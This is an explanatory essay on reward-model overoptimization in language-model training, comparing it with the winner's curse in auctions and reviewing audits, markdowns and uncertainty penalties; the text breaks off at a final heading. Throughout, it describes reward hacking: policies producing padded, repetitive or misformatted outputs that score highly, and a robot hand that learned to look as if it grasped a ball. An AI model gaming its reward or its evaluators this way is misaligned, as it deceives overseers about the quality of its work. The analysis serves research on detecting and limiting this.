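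The developer then plots both rewards against the KL divergence. A widening gap between the two lines shows only disappointment, meaning that the true reward falls short of the proxy. The warning sign is a fall in the true reward while the proxy still rises. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives an extreme case of a harmless gap, in which the proxy equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is off by the same amount, so the ranking is still correct and stronger selection never lowers the true reward.

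### The gold-scorer experiments

This kind of chart comes from Gao and colleagues. Their gold scorer, the large reward model that stood in for human judgment, had 6 billion parameters (adjustable numbers). They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the higher-scoring output as preferred. They set aside a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter language model against each proxy, using best-of-n and reinforcement learning.

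Let *d* be the square root of the KL divergence, and let *R* be the gain in gold reward over the original model. Two simple curves fitted the results:

- for best-of-n, *R* = *d*(*a* − *b* *d*)
- for reinforcement learning, *R* = *d*(*a* − *b* log *d*)

The constant *a* describes how quickly the true reward improves at first, and *b* describes how quickly further optimization reduces the gain. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at *d* = *a*/(2*b*), where it equals *a*²/(4*b*), and returns to zero at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the gain peaks at *d* = exp(*a*/*b* − 1). The reinforcement learning curve can't be right very close to the origin, because its slope there is infinite.

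For example, take best-of-n with *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.2. The gain peaks at 0.8 when *d* = 2, which is a KL divergence of 4 and means choosing from about 147 outputs. If a better reward model halved *b*, the peak gain would double to 1.6, but reaching it would take a KL divergence of 16, or about 24 million outputs. A developer with that reward model would run out of compute long before overoptimizing.

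The best-of-n curve has stronger support than the reinforcement learning curve. Gao and colleagues chose its form after seeing results only up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to *n* = 60,000. For the reinforcement learning curve, they tried several forms and kept the one that fitted and extrapolated best.

They also interpreted the constants. The proxy reward rises roughly in proportion to *d*. They attributed the difference between its slope and *a* to ordinary noise in the reward model, and *b* mostly to outputs so unlike the training data that the patterns the reward model learned no longer track quality. The experiments did not test the two causes separately.

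Larger reward models had a smaller *b*. For best-of-n, both constants changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the reward model's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the same *a* worked for every size, so a larger reward model helped only by slowing the erosion. More training data also helped, but the constants changed less regularly with it, and with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of any size were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than the smaller policy because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

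Plotting the true reward against the proxy reward is a better way to compare methods than measuring KL divergence. Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same reward, and a policy can also drift in ways that increase the divergence but affect neither reward. The two methods looked much more alike when true reward was plotted against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning began with a wider gap between the two and reached a higher peak in true reward.

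### What later experiments confirmed and revised

The reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments in place of a gold scorer, and the curve's typical error was half that of a quadratic in the KL divergence.

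Gao and colleagues had left open how the amount of preference data affects the curve. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) derived a limit for the case where true rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation *σ*. With *M* comparisons and a KL divergence of at most *K*, no method can raise the average true reward by more than the smaller of *σ*√(2*K*) and *σ*√(2 log(1 + 2*pM*)), where *p* is the share of all possible responses that are candidate answers to a given prompt. The first limit accounts for the initial rise in proportion to *d*. The second comes from the data, so optimizing beyond the point where the two are equal cannot increase the largest possible gain.

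Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold scorer of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (*M*). The best gain grew roughly in line with √(log *M*), which fitted far better than growth in proportion to *M* or √*M*. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 increases √(log *M*) by only 40 percent, so pushing back the peak takes a lot more data. For the smallest proxy, √(log *M*) and plain log *M* fitted almost equally well, at 0.992 and 0.990 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The experiments imitated reinforcement learning by reweighting sampled outputs, so the law still needs a test with a trained policy and human preferences.

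The shape of the curve can vary a lot between experiments. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained models with rewards based on rubrics, which are checklists of what a good answer should contain. On medical questions of a different kind from those in training, the gold score peaked at 31.2 percent around step 240 and averaged 28.2 percent over steps 400 to 600, while the proxy climbed to 72 percent. Some of that three-point drop may not be real, since the peak is the highest of many noisy measurements. On science questions, the average over the same steps was 17 points below the peak, which is much harder to explain that way.

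In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, the model's accuracy fell without first improving. At step 15 of 476, the model answered half of 84 held-out questions correctly. By step 45 this had fallen to a third, although the KL divergence was still below 0.01 and the proxy reward had risen. On a larger set of 320 questions, accuracy was 43 points lower after training than before, and the answers were longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. The early measurements rest on few questions, but the final drop is too large to be chance. Khalaf and colleagues had already shown in theory that the true reward can decline from the start, or fall first and recover later. A developer who looks only for a rise followed by a fall, or who first measures accuracy late in training, could miss such cases.

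### Why a reward model can pass its tests and still fail

Developers usually test a reward model by showing it pairs of outputs and counting how often it scores the better one higher. The pairs come from ordinary outputs, whereas optimization leads to unusual ones. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example with three possible outputs. Two of them each appear 49 percent of the time, with true qualities of 0.9 and 0.6 and proxy rewards of 0.62 and 0.48. The third appears 2 percent of the time and has a quality of only 0.4, but the reward model overvalues one of its features and gives it the highest proxy reward, 0.64.

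This reward model is good by the usual standards. Over ordinary outputs, its scores correlate at 0.88 with true quality, and it ranks 92 percent of random pairs of different outputs correctly. The table shows what happens under best-of-n.

| Outputs compared (*n*) | Average proxy reward | Average true quality | Chance of returning the worst output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.74 | 2% |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 8% |
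| 16 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 28% |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 87% |

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) tested how well benchmark scores predict what happens after optimization. They compared 14 reward models on mathematics problems, where answers can be checked. Existing benchmarks predicted the results of both best-of-n and reinforcement learning poorly. One reason was that a widely used benchmark paired short solutions written by people with wordy wrong ones from a language model, so a reward model could score well based on style.

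They also measured the "degree of overoptimization", which is the area between the proxy and gold curves divided by the area under the gold curve. This predicted later performance well, but measuring it took more than 500,000 model runs for each reward model. It also measures how far the gold score falls short of the proxy score, not whether the gold score declines. In the normal example from the first section, where half of the winner's score is error, it would equal 1 even though selecting harder never does harm. A test that needed less computation tracked the measure closely when each problem had several right and several wrong solutions from a variety of models. But the tests that tracked it most closely were not the best predictors of performance after reinforcement learning, and Kim and colleagues advised against treating the degree of overoptimization as a target.

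A newer benchmark did better, at least for best-of-n. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested 113 reward models on picking the one correct answer out of four, then used each to choose among 16 outputs on other tasks. The two sets of results correlated at 0.87. However, the sample included some very weak reward models, which makes a high correlation easier to get, and 16 outputs may not be enough to reach the point where the true reward starts to fall. A good score on this benchmark is therefore some evidence that a reward model will hold up under light selection, but much weaker evidence that it will under heavy selection.

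The same benchmark was a poor guide for reinforcement learning. Among 17 reward models, those with scores from about 50 to 68 produced similarly good policies. Performance dropped sharply when the reward model and policy came from different model families, and some top-scoring reward models then barely helped. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) also notes that more accurate reward models do not necessarily lead to stronger language models. Malik and colleagues concluded that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for good training.

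### When a model evaluates its own choices

One easy mistake is to evaluate choices with the same model that made them. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* checked for this mistake in studies published from 2015 to 2024 in *Management Science*, a leading journal. To qualify, a study had to estimate a model from data, use it to improve a decision, such as a price or a medical treatment, and report the improvement. A language model screened 875 abstracts, the authors read the 111 papers that looked relevant, and 55 qualified. Of these, 53 calculated the improvement from a model's predictions rather than from observed outcomes, and 35 used the same model that had chosen the decisions.

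Many of the 53 studies did not defend this practice. Of those that did, 25 cited the model's accuracy, 19 cited the stability of its results when they resampled the data, and 7 cited its calibration, meaning that its predictions matched observed averages. Four trained a second model on separate data for the evaluation. The survey covers one journal and does not establish how many of the reported improvements were false, but it shows how widely researchers accept these defenses.

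None of the defenses is enough. In the paper's noiseless example from the first section, suppose the real outcome rises steadily over the first 99 percent of the range and then drops to zero at the end, where the model recommends treatment. A straight line fits the data with a typical error of 6 percent of the best possible outcome, but it predicts 99.5 percent of that outcome at the point where the real outcome is zero. Accuracy and calibration are averages over past treatments, few of which were at the far end. Resampling doesn't help either, because every large sample gives the same line.

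A second example shows why separate training data fails even when the model has the right form. Suppose refugees' job prospects depend on a skill and not on which of two cities they live in, and nearly all past refugees went to city B. The data then can't show whether the skill matters everywhere or only in B. Statisticians often add a penalty for large effects to keep estimates stable, and here the penalty makes the model attribute half of the skill's effect to B alone. The model therefore underestimates how much a lack of skill hurts people in city A. Assigning refugees by its predictions sends the less skilled there, with a predicted gain of about a fifth of the skill's true effect, but the real gain is zero. A second model trained on fresh data with the same penalty makes the same error, so it wrongly appears to confirm the gain.

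Another simulation placed refugees in 43 American locations and was set up so that no assignment could raise overall employment. Models were trained on 33,000 simulated refugees, and a published assignment method was applied. By the method's own predictions, employment rose by around 60 percent, which is within the range of gains reported in real studies.

Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), who developed the original method, responded in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices* by checking the model's predictions against real outcomes. They looked at refugees whom an agency had happened to send where the algorithm would have sent them, and gave more weight to those whose placement had been unlikely. The model had predicted that employment would rise by 13.2 percentage points from a base of 33.7 percent. The check gave an estimated rise of 14.2 points, with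 a 95 percent confidence interval from −0.4 to 28.8. On newer data, the model predicted a rise of 8.4 points and the check gave 4.3, with an interval from −7.0 to 15.7. In some other versions of the check, the interval excluded zero.

Bansak and colleagues concluded that the winner's curse had not driven their original results. Their estimates somewhat support this, but the intervals are wide enough to allow for a considerable overestimate. The researchers suggested that their models had smoothed out real differences between locations and so underestimated the best matches. If so, whether a model overestimates or underestimates the best matches depends on its details and can only be determined from outcomes.

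A resettlement agency never learns how a refugee would have done in another city, but a language model developer can produce the output that the reward model selects and pay someone to judge it. Developers therefore have little excuse for reporting the proxy reward as their result. They have little more excuse for reporting the score from a second reward model trained on the other half of the same data, because that model is likely to share the first one's faults.

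### Choosing a judge and keeping it honest

A sound audit needs either real outcomes, such as whether a program passes its tests, or a judge whose errors are independent of the score used for selection. Independence matters more than accuracy, because paying for more prompts averages out independent errors but not shared ones. In the first section's example, the best of 16 outputs scores 2.50 but is worth only 1.25. Suppose a second judge makes errors of the same size as the reward model's. If the two sets of errors are independent, the judge's average score approaches 1.25 over many prompts. If they have a correlation of one half, it approaches about 1.88, and the audit understates the overoptimization. Combining several judges doesn't remove a fault they all share.

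Gao and colleagues treated their gold scorer as right by definition, but in a real audit, a large model used as the judge is only another proxy. One of their prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was the correct one, "A sponge", which the gold scorer gave 0.48. The best of 30,000 was a sentence about potholes letting water in, which it gave a higher score, 0.55. Gao and colleagues also warned that reward models tend to have a lot in common, and that their setup leaves out any difference between what human judges reward and what they want. As an example of that difference, they cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball.

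*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (2026) measures this weakness by how often a judge passes attempts known to have failed. A developer can do the same by checking the outcomes of a modest number of outputs, ideally those with the highest proxy reward, since selection will return those.

An audit also becomes less reliable when a developer uses it to choose between policies. Suppose a developer measures 20 saved copies of a policy that are all equally good, each with an independent standard error of 0.05. The highest measurement will be about 0.09 too high on average. A developer who uses the measured curve to choose a copy, or to choose *n*, therefore has to measure the chosen one again on fresh prompts. Aouad and colleagues picked the best *n* and measured its gain on the same 128 prompts, so the best gains in their experiments are probably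 slightly too high.

Fresh prompts do not correct for the judge's errors. A developer who keeps adjusting the reward model until the judge approves also selects for those errors, so the judge has become part of the reward. The final measurement should come from outcomes or from a judge that was not used for any of those adjustments.

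## Marking down estimates

If an audit finds that the winning estimates are too high, one remedy is to lower them. Bidders do this when they shade their bids, and economists have worked out how much a rational bidder should shade. Lowering a reward model's scores in the same way usually doesn't change which output wins. Marking some outputs down more than others can change the winner, but it helps only if the larger markdowns fall on the outputs that the reward model has overrated.

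### Two reasons to bid low

A rational bidder lowers its bid in two steps. It first works out what the object would be worth on average if its estimate were the highest, because that is when it expects to win. It then bids below that figure to leave itself a profit. *Level-k Auctions* (2007), a paper on how bidders reason about their rivals, calls the first step value adjustment and the second the bidding trade-off.

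Only the first step corrects an error. A collector who knows exactly what a painting is worth to them has no error to correct, but should still bid less than that, since paying the full value would leave no gain. Lowering the bid increases the gain from winning but makes winning less likely, and the best compromise depends on what rivals are likely to bid.

In 1977, Robert Wilson worked out the theory for auctions of objects whose value is unknown but the same for every bidder. Paul Milgrom and Robert Weber extended it in 1982 to auctions that mix common and private value. Lauermann and Speit (2023) trace the classic results for a known number of rivals to Milgrom and Weber, and add that not knowing the number makes a large difference when the value is common, because the bidder then can't tell how much to infer from winning. An oil company submitting a sealed bid faced this problem because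 it didn't know how many rivals it had.

### A worked example

The laboratory auctions that Kagel ran with Dan Levin and others are simple enough to solve by hand. The experimenter picks a value at random from a wide range and privately gives each bidder a signal, which is equally likely to be anywhere within *e* dollars of the value. On average, *n* signals split this interval into *n* + 1 equal gaps, so the highest signal lies one gap below the top. That puts it *e*(*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1) above the true value. Unless the signal is near the end of the range, a bidder who holds the highest signal *x* should therefore expect the object to be worth

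*x* − *e*(*n* − 1)/(*n* + 1).

If *x* is $100 and *e* is $12, this comes to $92.80 with four bidders and $91.00 with seven.

The second step uses the condition from the lease-sale studies, *V* = *b* + *G*/*g*. Suppose there are four bidders and all of them shade by the same amount. If a bidder with a signal of $100 ties with its best rival, the object is worth $94 on average. The bidder wins one time in four, and each extra dollar it bids raises its chance of winning by 1/24, so *G*/*g* is $6 and the equilibrium bid is $88. The same calculation gives $88 for any number of bidders.

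| Bidders | Expected value if $100 is the highest signal | Correction for the overestimate | Further reduction for profit | Equilibrium bid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $96.00 | $4.00 | $8.00 | $88.00 |
| 4 | $92.80 | $7.20 | $4.80 | $88.00 |
| 7 | $91.00 | $9.00 | $3.00 | $88.00 |
| 23 | $89.00 | $11.00 | $1.00 | $88.00 |

With more rivals, the correction grows and the profit shrinks by the same amount. The equilibrium bid can never lose money, since a signal of $100 rules out any value below $88. Both results depend on the signals being evenly spread. Wilson's main result is more general. Under suitable conditions, the winning bid approaches the true value as the number of bidders grows, even though no bidder knows that value. Here the winning bid falls short by 2*e*/(*n* + 1) on average, which shrinks toward zero.

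Real bidders found the first step hard. Kagel reports that in one set of early auctions, 82 percent of the winning bids by inexperienced bidders were above the expected value given the highest signal. In another set with *e* at $12, inexperienced winners lost an average of $1.32 with four bidders and $3.75 with seven. If the person with the highest signal had bid that signal, the losses would have been around $7.20 and $9.00, so the winners shaded their bids by at most about $6 and $5. They understood that they should bid below their signals, but they didn't shade enough to cover even the correction, and they shaded no more against six rivals than against three.

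### The oil companies' rules of thumb

An oil company faced a harder problem, because it did not know the spread of its rivals' errors or how many of them would bid. A simple rule is to bid a fixed fraction of one's estimate. Economists assumed the companies did this when they rescaled each company's bids. Capen, Clapp and Campbell advised companies to lower the fraction when they knew less than their rivals, when they were less sure of their own estimate, and when there were more than about three bidders. In smaller auctions, competition from a second or third rival can raise a company's best bid by more than the correction lowers it.

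The public records contain the bids but not the estimates behind them, so outsiders don't know exactly what fractions of their estimates the companies bid. The rescaling test, with its median best multiple of 0.80, measures how much further the bids should have come down and can't be used to work out how far below the estimates they already were.

The spread of the bids gives a rough idea of how large the correction needed to be. Among serious competitors, the highest bid was commonly five to ten times the lowest. Suppose the estimates varied as much as the bids, and geologists were as likely to overestimate a tract's value by a given factor as to underestimate it by that factor. The true value would then typically lie near the geometric midpoint between the highest and lowest estimates, and the highest would be too high by the square root of their ratio, a factor of 2.2 to 3.2. The company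 holding that estimate would have had to bid no more than about 30 to 45 percent of it to break even. This probably overstates the correction, because bids also varied with how far each company bid below its own estimate, but a reduction of 10 or 20 percent would still have been far too small.

### Why an equal markdown leaves the choice unchanged

Suppose a reward model gives three outputs scores of 3.0, 2.5 and 1.0. Subtracting 1 from each score gives 2.0, 1.5 and 0, and halving the original scores gives 1.5, 1.25 and 0.5. The first output still scores highest in both cases. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that best-of-n depends on the scores only through their ranks. It therefore returns the same output after any adjustment, however large, that keeps the scores in the same order.

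The same is true in the auction equilibrium above, where everybody shades by $12 and the bidder with the highest signal still wins. Shading helps the winner by lowering the price, but best-of-n has no price.

The auction formula also has the wrong inputs for best-of-n. A bidder marks down more when there are more rivals because the rivals' hidden estimates are of the same object, and winning reveals that all of them were lower. A reward model's scores are all visible, and each is for a different output. In the normal example, where half of the variation in scores is error, a score of 2.50 implies an expected quality of 1.25 whether the output beat 3 others or 99. The markdown depends on the score and its reliability, and the number of outputs matters only because having more of them makes a high top score more likely.

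An equal markdown is still useful when the developer compares the winning score with something outside the set, as in forecasting the quality that users will get or deciding whether more samples are worth their cost. In the normal example, going from 16 outputs to 32 raises the average winning score by 0.43 but the true quality by only 0.21. If the extra computation is worth buying only for a quality gain above 0.3, a developer who relies on the raw scores will buy it by mistake, and correcting the scores prevents this.

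A developer can also use the markdown to decide when to fall back on a default. Suppose a customer-service system has a stored reply that people have carefully rated at 1.5. A new output with a score of 2.50 is worth only 1.25 on average, so the system should send the stored reply. Doing so is the nearest equivalent to staying out of an auction. To find the markdown factor, the developer can have a better judge rate a sample of outputs and fit a straight line that predicts the ratings from the reward model's scores. The slope estimates the reliability, as long as the judge's errors are unrelated to the reward model's.

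The ranking argument applies only to systems that always return the top scorer. Softened selection picks an output at random, with probabilities that depend on the scores, so shrinking the scores makes the choice more even. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) found that softened selection helped modestly in controlling robots. The argument also requires an adjustment that preserves the order of the scores, which would be the wrong kind of adjustment if the top scorers are worse than the outputs below them.

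The earlier example of a reward model that scores incorrect answers less consistently than correct ones shows this second limit. An answer that scores 1.33 is correct 70 percent of the time, the highest chance at any score, while an answer that scores 4 is correct 14 percent of the time. With plenty of answers to choose from, a system that returned the one scoring closest to 1.33 would be right about 70 percent of the time, far more often than best-of-n. A developer could learn how the chance of being correct changes with the score by checking outcomes, but would need to check enough of the rare top-scoring answers to see where that chance starts to fall.

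### Penalizing uncertain scores

When some of a reward model's scores are more reliable than others, the markdown should vary between outputs. Suppose true quality is normally distributed with mean zero and variance 1. Output A scores 3.0 with an error variance of 2, and output B scores 2.0 with an error variance of 0.5. By Bayes' rule, an output's expected quality is its score divided by 1 plus its error variance. That is 1.0 for A and 1.33 for B, so B is the better choice despite its lower score.

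Pessimism subtracts a multiple *k* of the error's standard deviation from each score. With *k* = 1, A comes to 1.59 and B to 1.29, so A still wins. With *k* = 2, they come to 0.17 and 0.59, and B wins. Here the penalty gives the right answer only if *k* is above about 1.4. Unlike Bayes' rule, which pulls uncertain scores toward the average and so raises very low ones, a penalty lowers every score.

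If the prior and the error variances are right, choosing the output with the highest Bayesian estimate gives the best average quality, and any further pessimism reduces it. But pessimism can limit the loss from choosing the wrong output even when the developer doesn't know the prior. If the penalties are large enough that no output's penalized score exceeds its true reward, the chosen output's true reward is at least its own penalized score. Because the chosen output has the highest penalized score, its true reward is also at least the penalized score of the best output. The loss is therefore no more than the gap between the best output's true reward and its penalized score. This limit doesn't depend on how overrated the other outputs are, but it rises with the penalty on the best output.

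### Measuring how unusual an output is

An ordinary reward model gives only a score, so the hard part is finding out how uncertain that score is. *From Curiosity to Caution*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, uses unfamiliarity as a substitute for uncertainty. It adapts "curiosity" methods from reinforcement learning, which train a network to predict something about each situation and reward the learner for going where the predictions fail. The paper's method, called caution, penalizes those failures instead.

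A reward model converts a text into long lists of numbers, layer by layer, before it produces a score. The researchers took the numbers from an intermediate layer and trained a smaller network, the predictor, to reproduce them from the text. They trained it on ordinary answers by the language model to questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, and did not need to know which answers were correct. The predictor does well on texts like those in its training and badly on unusual ones. The squared distance between its prediction and the reward model's actual numbers serves as the uncertainty *α*. The system then returns the output with the highest value of

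proxy reward − *k* × *α*.

Computing *α* costs about as much as computing the reward itself.

### What the theorem assumes

The theorem in *From Curiosity to Caution* models each output as a list of numbers with a joint normal distribution. The true reward is a weighted sum over only a few familiar directions in this space. The reward model gives these directions the correct weights, but it also gives weight to unfamiliar directions unrelated to quality. The predictor has trained only on the familiar directions, so its error measures how far an output extends into the unfamiliar ones.

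Under these assumptions, ordinary best-of-n loses a fixed share of the best possible result however large *n* becomes. It achieves 1/√(1 + *s*) of the quality of the best output, where *s* is the variance of the reward model's error divided by the variance of the true reward. With *s* = 1 this is 71 percent, which matches the 1.25 out of 1.77 in the normal example. With a strong enough penalty, the loss stays below a constant as *n* grows. Since the best output keeps getting better, the share lost shrinks to zero.

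Suppose there is one unfamiliar direction, the error along it has a standard deviation of 1, and the predictor measures its size perfectly. With *k* = 1, the loss is at most 0.80 on average. At 100 outputs, the theorem guarantees a quality of at least 1.71, slightly less than the 1.77 that ordinary best-of-n achieves. The guaranteed minimum overtakes ordinary best-of-n at just under 200 outputs, and at 10,000 it is 3.05, compared with 2.72. The penalized system may do better than its guarantee at any *n*, but the guarantee is most useful when *n* is large.

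The theorem assumes that the reward model errs only where outputs are unfamiliar. The researchers call the setting a simplified abstraction. The predictor should learn from texts on which the reward model is reliable, but in the experiments it learned from the language model's own answers. This matters because an answer can be typical of a language model and still contain a feature that the reward model overrates.

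### What the experiments found

The researchers used a language model with 3 billion parameters and drew up to 512 answers per question. They tested choosing an answer by the reward model alone, by the lowest uncertainty alone, and by the two combined. Besides GSM8K, they used MATH-500 (harder mathematics problems) and BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning tasks), without retraining the predictor for either. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first at the best-performing *n* and then at 512.

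| Questions | Reward model alone | Lowest uncertainty alone | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

The penalty clearly helped on GSM8K. At 512 answers, it raised accuracy by 9.6 percentage points over the reward model alone. *From Curiosity to Caution* reports relative gains of 4.2 and 15.5 percent. In percentage points, the penalty's best result was 3.3 above the reward model's best and 11.1 above the reward model's result at 512. The paper also describes accuracy as rising steadily with the number of answers, but its table shows a drop of 1.5 points from the peak.

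On both harder sets, the penalty alone worked better than the penalty combined with the reward model. The researchers explain that the reward model's scores become unreliable on problems so far from its training. Formatting is a simpler explanation that probably contributes too. The questions asked for the final answer in a set format, which typical answers followed. In one GSM8K example, the reward model's top choice out of 1,000 was long, wrong and in the wrong format, and the penalty dropped it to 996th place. On another question, the penalty raised a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th place to first. The researchers note that on easier problems most answers contain the correct result and the penalty filters out those with the wrong format. The method may therefore have been detecting broken formatting as much as doubtful reasoning, and a developer who can check the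 format directly might get some of the same benefit with less effort.

The method worked best when the penalty was strong. On a scale where 0 uses only the reward and 1 uses only the uncertainty, a weight of 0.2 raised accuracy at 512 answers by 1.3 points, while 0.8 raised it by 9.8. Replacing the reward model's internal numbers with those of a random network nearly removed the benefit, and even at its best *n*, that version never beat the reward model alone. A more elaborate predictor also did worse, even though it reproduced the numbers more accurately. The researchers attribute this to the predictor becoming good at reproducing unusual texts too, so its errors no longer singled them out. Prediction error therefore indicates that a text is unfamiliar but doesn't directly measure how wrong its score might be, and its usefulness depends on tuning.

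### Bayesian reward models

Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment*, estimated the uncertainty from the preference data instead. A reward model's score depends on adjustable weights, and the data determine some combinations of weights more precisely than others. After ordinary training, the researchers measured how quickly the fit to the data worsened as the weights moved away from their trained values. If moving the weights in some direction hardly changes the fit, their position along that direction is uncertain. This method, called a Laplace approximation, turns each score into a normal distribution centered on the original score. The distribution is wider for outputs whose scores depend on poorly determined weights.

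They then subtracted *k* times either the standard deviation or the variance. Subtracting a multiple of the standard deviation gives a lower confidence bound. With *k* = 1.64, the true reward would lie above the bound 95 percent of the time if the normal distribution is right. In practice, the developer has to tune *k*.

Yang and colleagues trained a 70-million-parameter proxy on the judgments of a 7-billion-parameter gold scorer, then drew 12,500 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. With the ordinary proxy, the gold score eventually fell as *n* grew. Both penalties reduced the damage, the variance penalty perhaps slightly more. They plotted these results for several values of *k* but did not state the size of the gain, so it is hard to say whether the method does better or worse than caution.

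Caution measures how unusual a text looks and needs no preference labels, while the Bayesian method measures how well the labels determine the text's score. The Bayesian method can therefore, in principle, accept an unusual text whose score depends only on well-established features. *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* (2024) separates uncertainty caused by insufficient labels from disagreement among people, which more data would not remove. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) applies a penalty closer to caution during policy optimization, based on how far an output's internal representation lies from those of ordinary outputs. The choice of method may matter less than the choice of model, since *RewardUQ* (2026) compared common ways of estimating uncertainty and found that the reward model's size and the model it started from mattered most.

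### When the judge is confidently wrong

All these penalties assume that the reward model's errors are largest where its estimated uncertainty is high. Some errors fit this pattern. In an example from Yang and colleagues, an overoptimized policy wrote a reply that keeps repeating phrases such as "ensure quality and quality". The proxy gave the reply 7.1 and the gold scorer gave it −0.9. Hardly any normal text looks like that, so a good measure of unfamiliarity should catch it.

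A bias that the reward model learned from plentiful data is much harder to catch. Suppose a reward model that has learned to reward length, as in Gao and colleagues' example, compares a padded answer with a concise one:

| Answer | True quality | Proxy reward | Estimated uncertainty | Proxy reward minus uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.2 | 2.8 |
| Concise | 2.2 | 2.4 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

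The reward model was trained on many long answers, so its score for the padded answer is more certain than its score for the concise one. The uncertainty penalty therefore increases the padded answer's lead from 0.6 to 1.0, and a stronger penalty would increase it further.

More data of the same kind doesn't help. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review by statisticians, treats such failures as misspecification, meaning that the reward model's form cannot express what people want. The Bayesian calculation estimates only the weights, on the assumption that the form is right. As comparisons accumulate, the estimated uncertainty shrinks but the bias stays. Texaco had a similar problem in the Gulf, where its estimates were too high even before selection.

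Some evidence suggests that the estimated uncertainty often fails to reflect the reward model's errors. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) measured uncertainty by the disagreement among several versions of a reward model. Their combined predictions were well calibrated, but the disagreement was only weakly correlated with the actual error. Gleave and Irving suspected that the versions were too alike because they all came from the same language model. In the caution experiments, the combined method still lost 7.5 points on BigBench-Hard between its best *n* and *n* = 512, so the penalty failed to catch many of the reward model's mistakes.

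Before relying on a penalty, a developer can check whether overrating increases with estimated uncertainty among outputs with high proxy rewards. This requires a set of such outputs whose true quality is known from outcomes or a trustworthy judge. If the most uncertain outputs are also the most overrated, a penalty should help, and the developer can choose *k* on some of the prompts and measure the benefit on the rest. If uncertainty and overrating are unrelated among these outputs, no value of *k* will fix the selection, even if they are closely related among ordinary outputs.

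## Deciding how many candidates to compare

Comparing fewer outputs can help even when the reward model is confidently wrong, while a penalty for uncertainty doesn't. Four outputs are less likely to include one with an extreme scoring error than four thousand are. Bidders face a similar problem, but they can't choose how many rivals they have. They can only adjust their bids for the number, and the evidence on how well they do this is mixed.

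### Losses on crowded tracts

Kagel reports that Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau found that winners lost money on average on wildcat tracts that drew seven or more bids. Companies may have neglected the winner's curse, which calls for a larger correction when there are more rivals. The three economists preferred another explanation, that companies didn't know how many rivals would bid. Most tracts drew fewer than six bids, so a company would have expected about six or fewer and lowered its bid only enough for that number.

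The normal example shows how this could happen. Suppose the companies' estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1, and every company shades its bid by 1.03, just enough to break even on average when four bid. If only two bid, the higher estimate is 0.56 too high on average and the winner makes 0.47. If seven bid, the highest estimate is 1.35 too high and the winner loses 0.32. Companies can therefore lose money on the most crowded tracts even if they understand the curse and allow correctly for a typical sale.

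Experimenters can control the number of bidders in the laboratory. In 1983, Max Bazerman and William Samuelson had business students bid on jars of coins and paper clips, each worth $8, in groups of 4 to 26. The students' average estimate was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01. Students did not bid significantly less in larger groups, and winning bids rose with group size. Kagel cautions that a handful of grossly inflated bids strongly influenced the average winning bid, and the students got no feedback between auctions.

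Kagel and Levin (1986) gave bidders feedback after every auction and recruited people who had already taken part in at least one such experiment. With three or four bidders, winners made an average of $4.32, compared with $7.48 if everyone had bid as equilibrium theory predicts. With six or seven, they lost $0.54, when theory predicted a profit of $4.82. Three of the groups bid in auctions of both sizes:

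| Group | Bidders | Average profit | Predicted profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | $7.53 | $6.51 |
| First | 5–7 | −$2.92 | $3.64 |
| Second | 4 | $5.83 | $8.56 |
| Second | 6 | $1.89 | $4.70 |
| Third | 4 | $1.70 | $6.38 |
| Third | 7 | −$2.74 | $5.03 |

When the auctions grew, profit in the second group fell by about as much as theory predicts. In the other two groups, it fell by more than three times as much. Individuals also bid more when they had more rivals, although the equilibrium bid in these auctions hardly depends on the number of rivals. They had learned to bid sensibly in small auctions but did not apply what they had learned to larger ones.

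### How oil companies responded to more rivals

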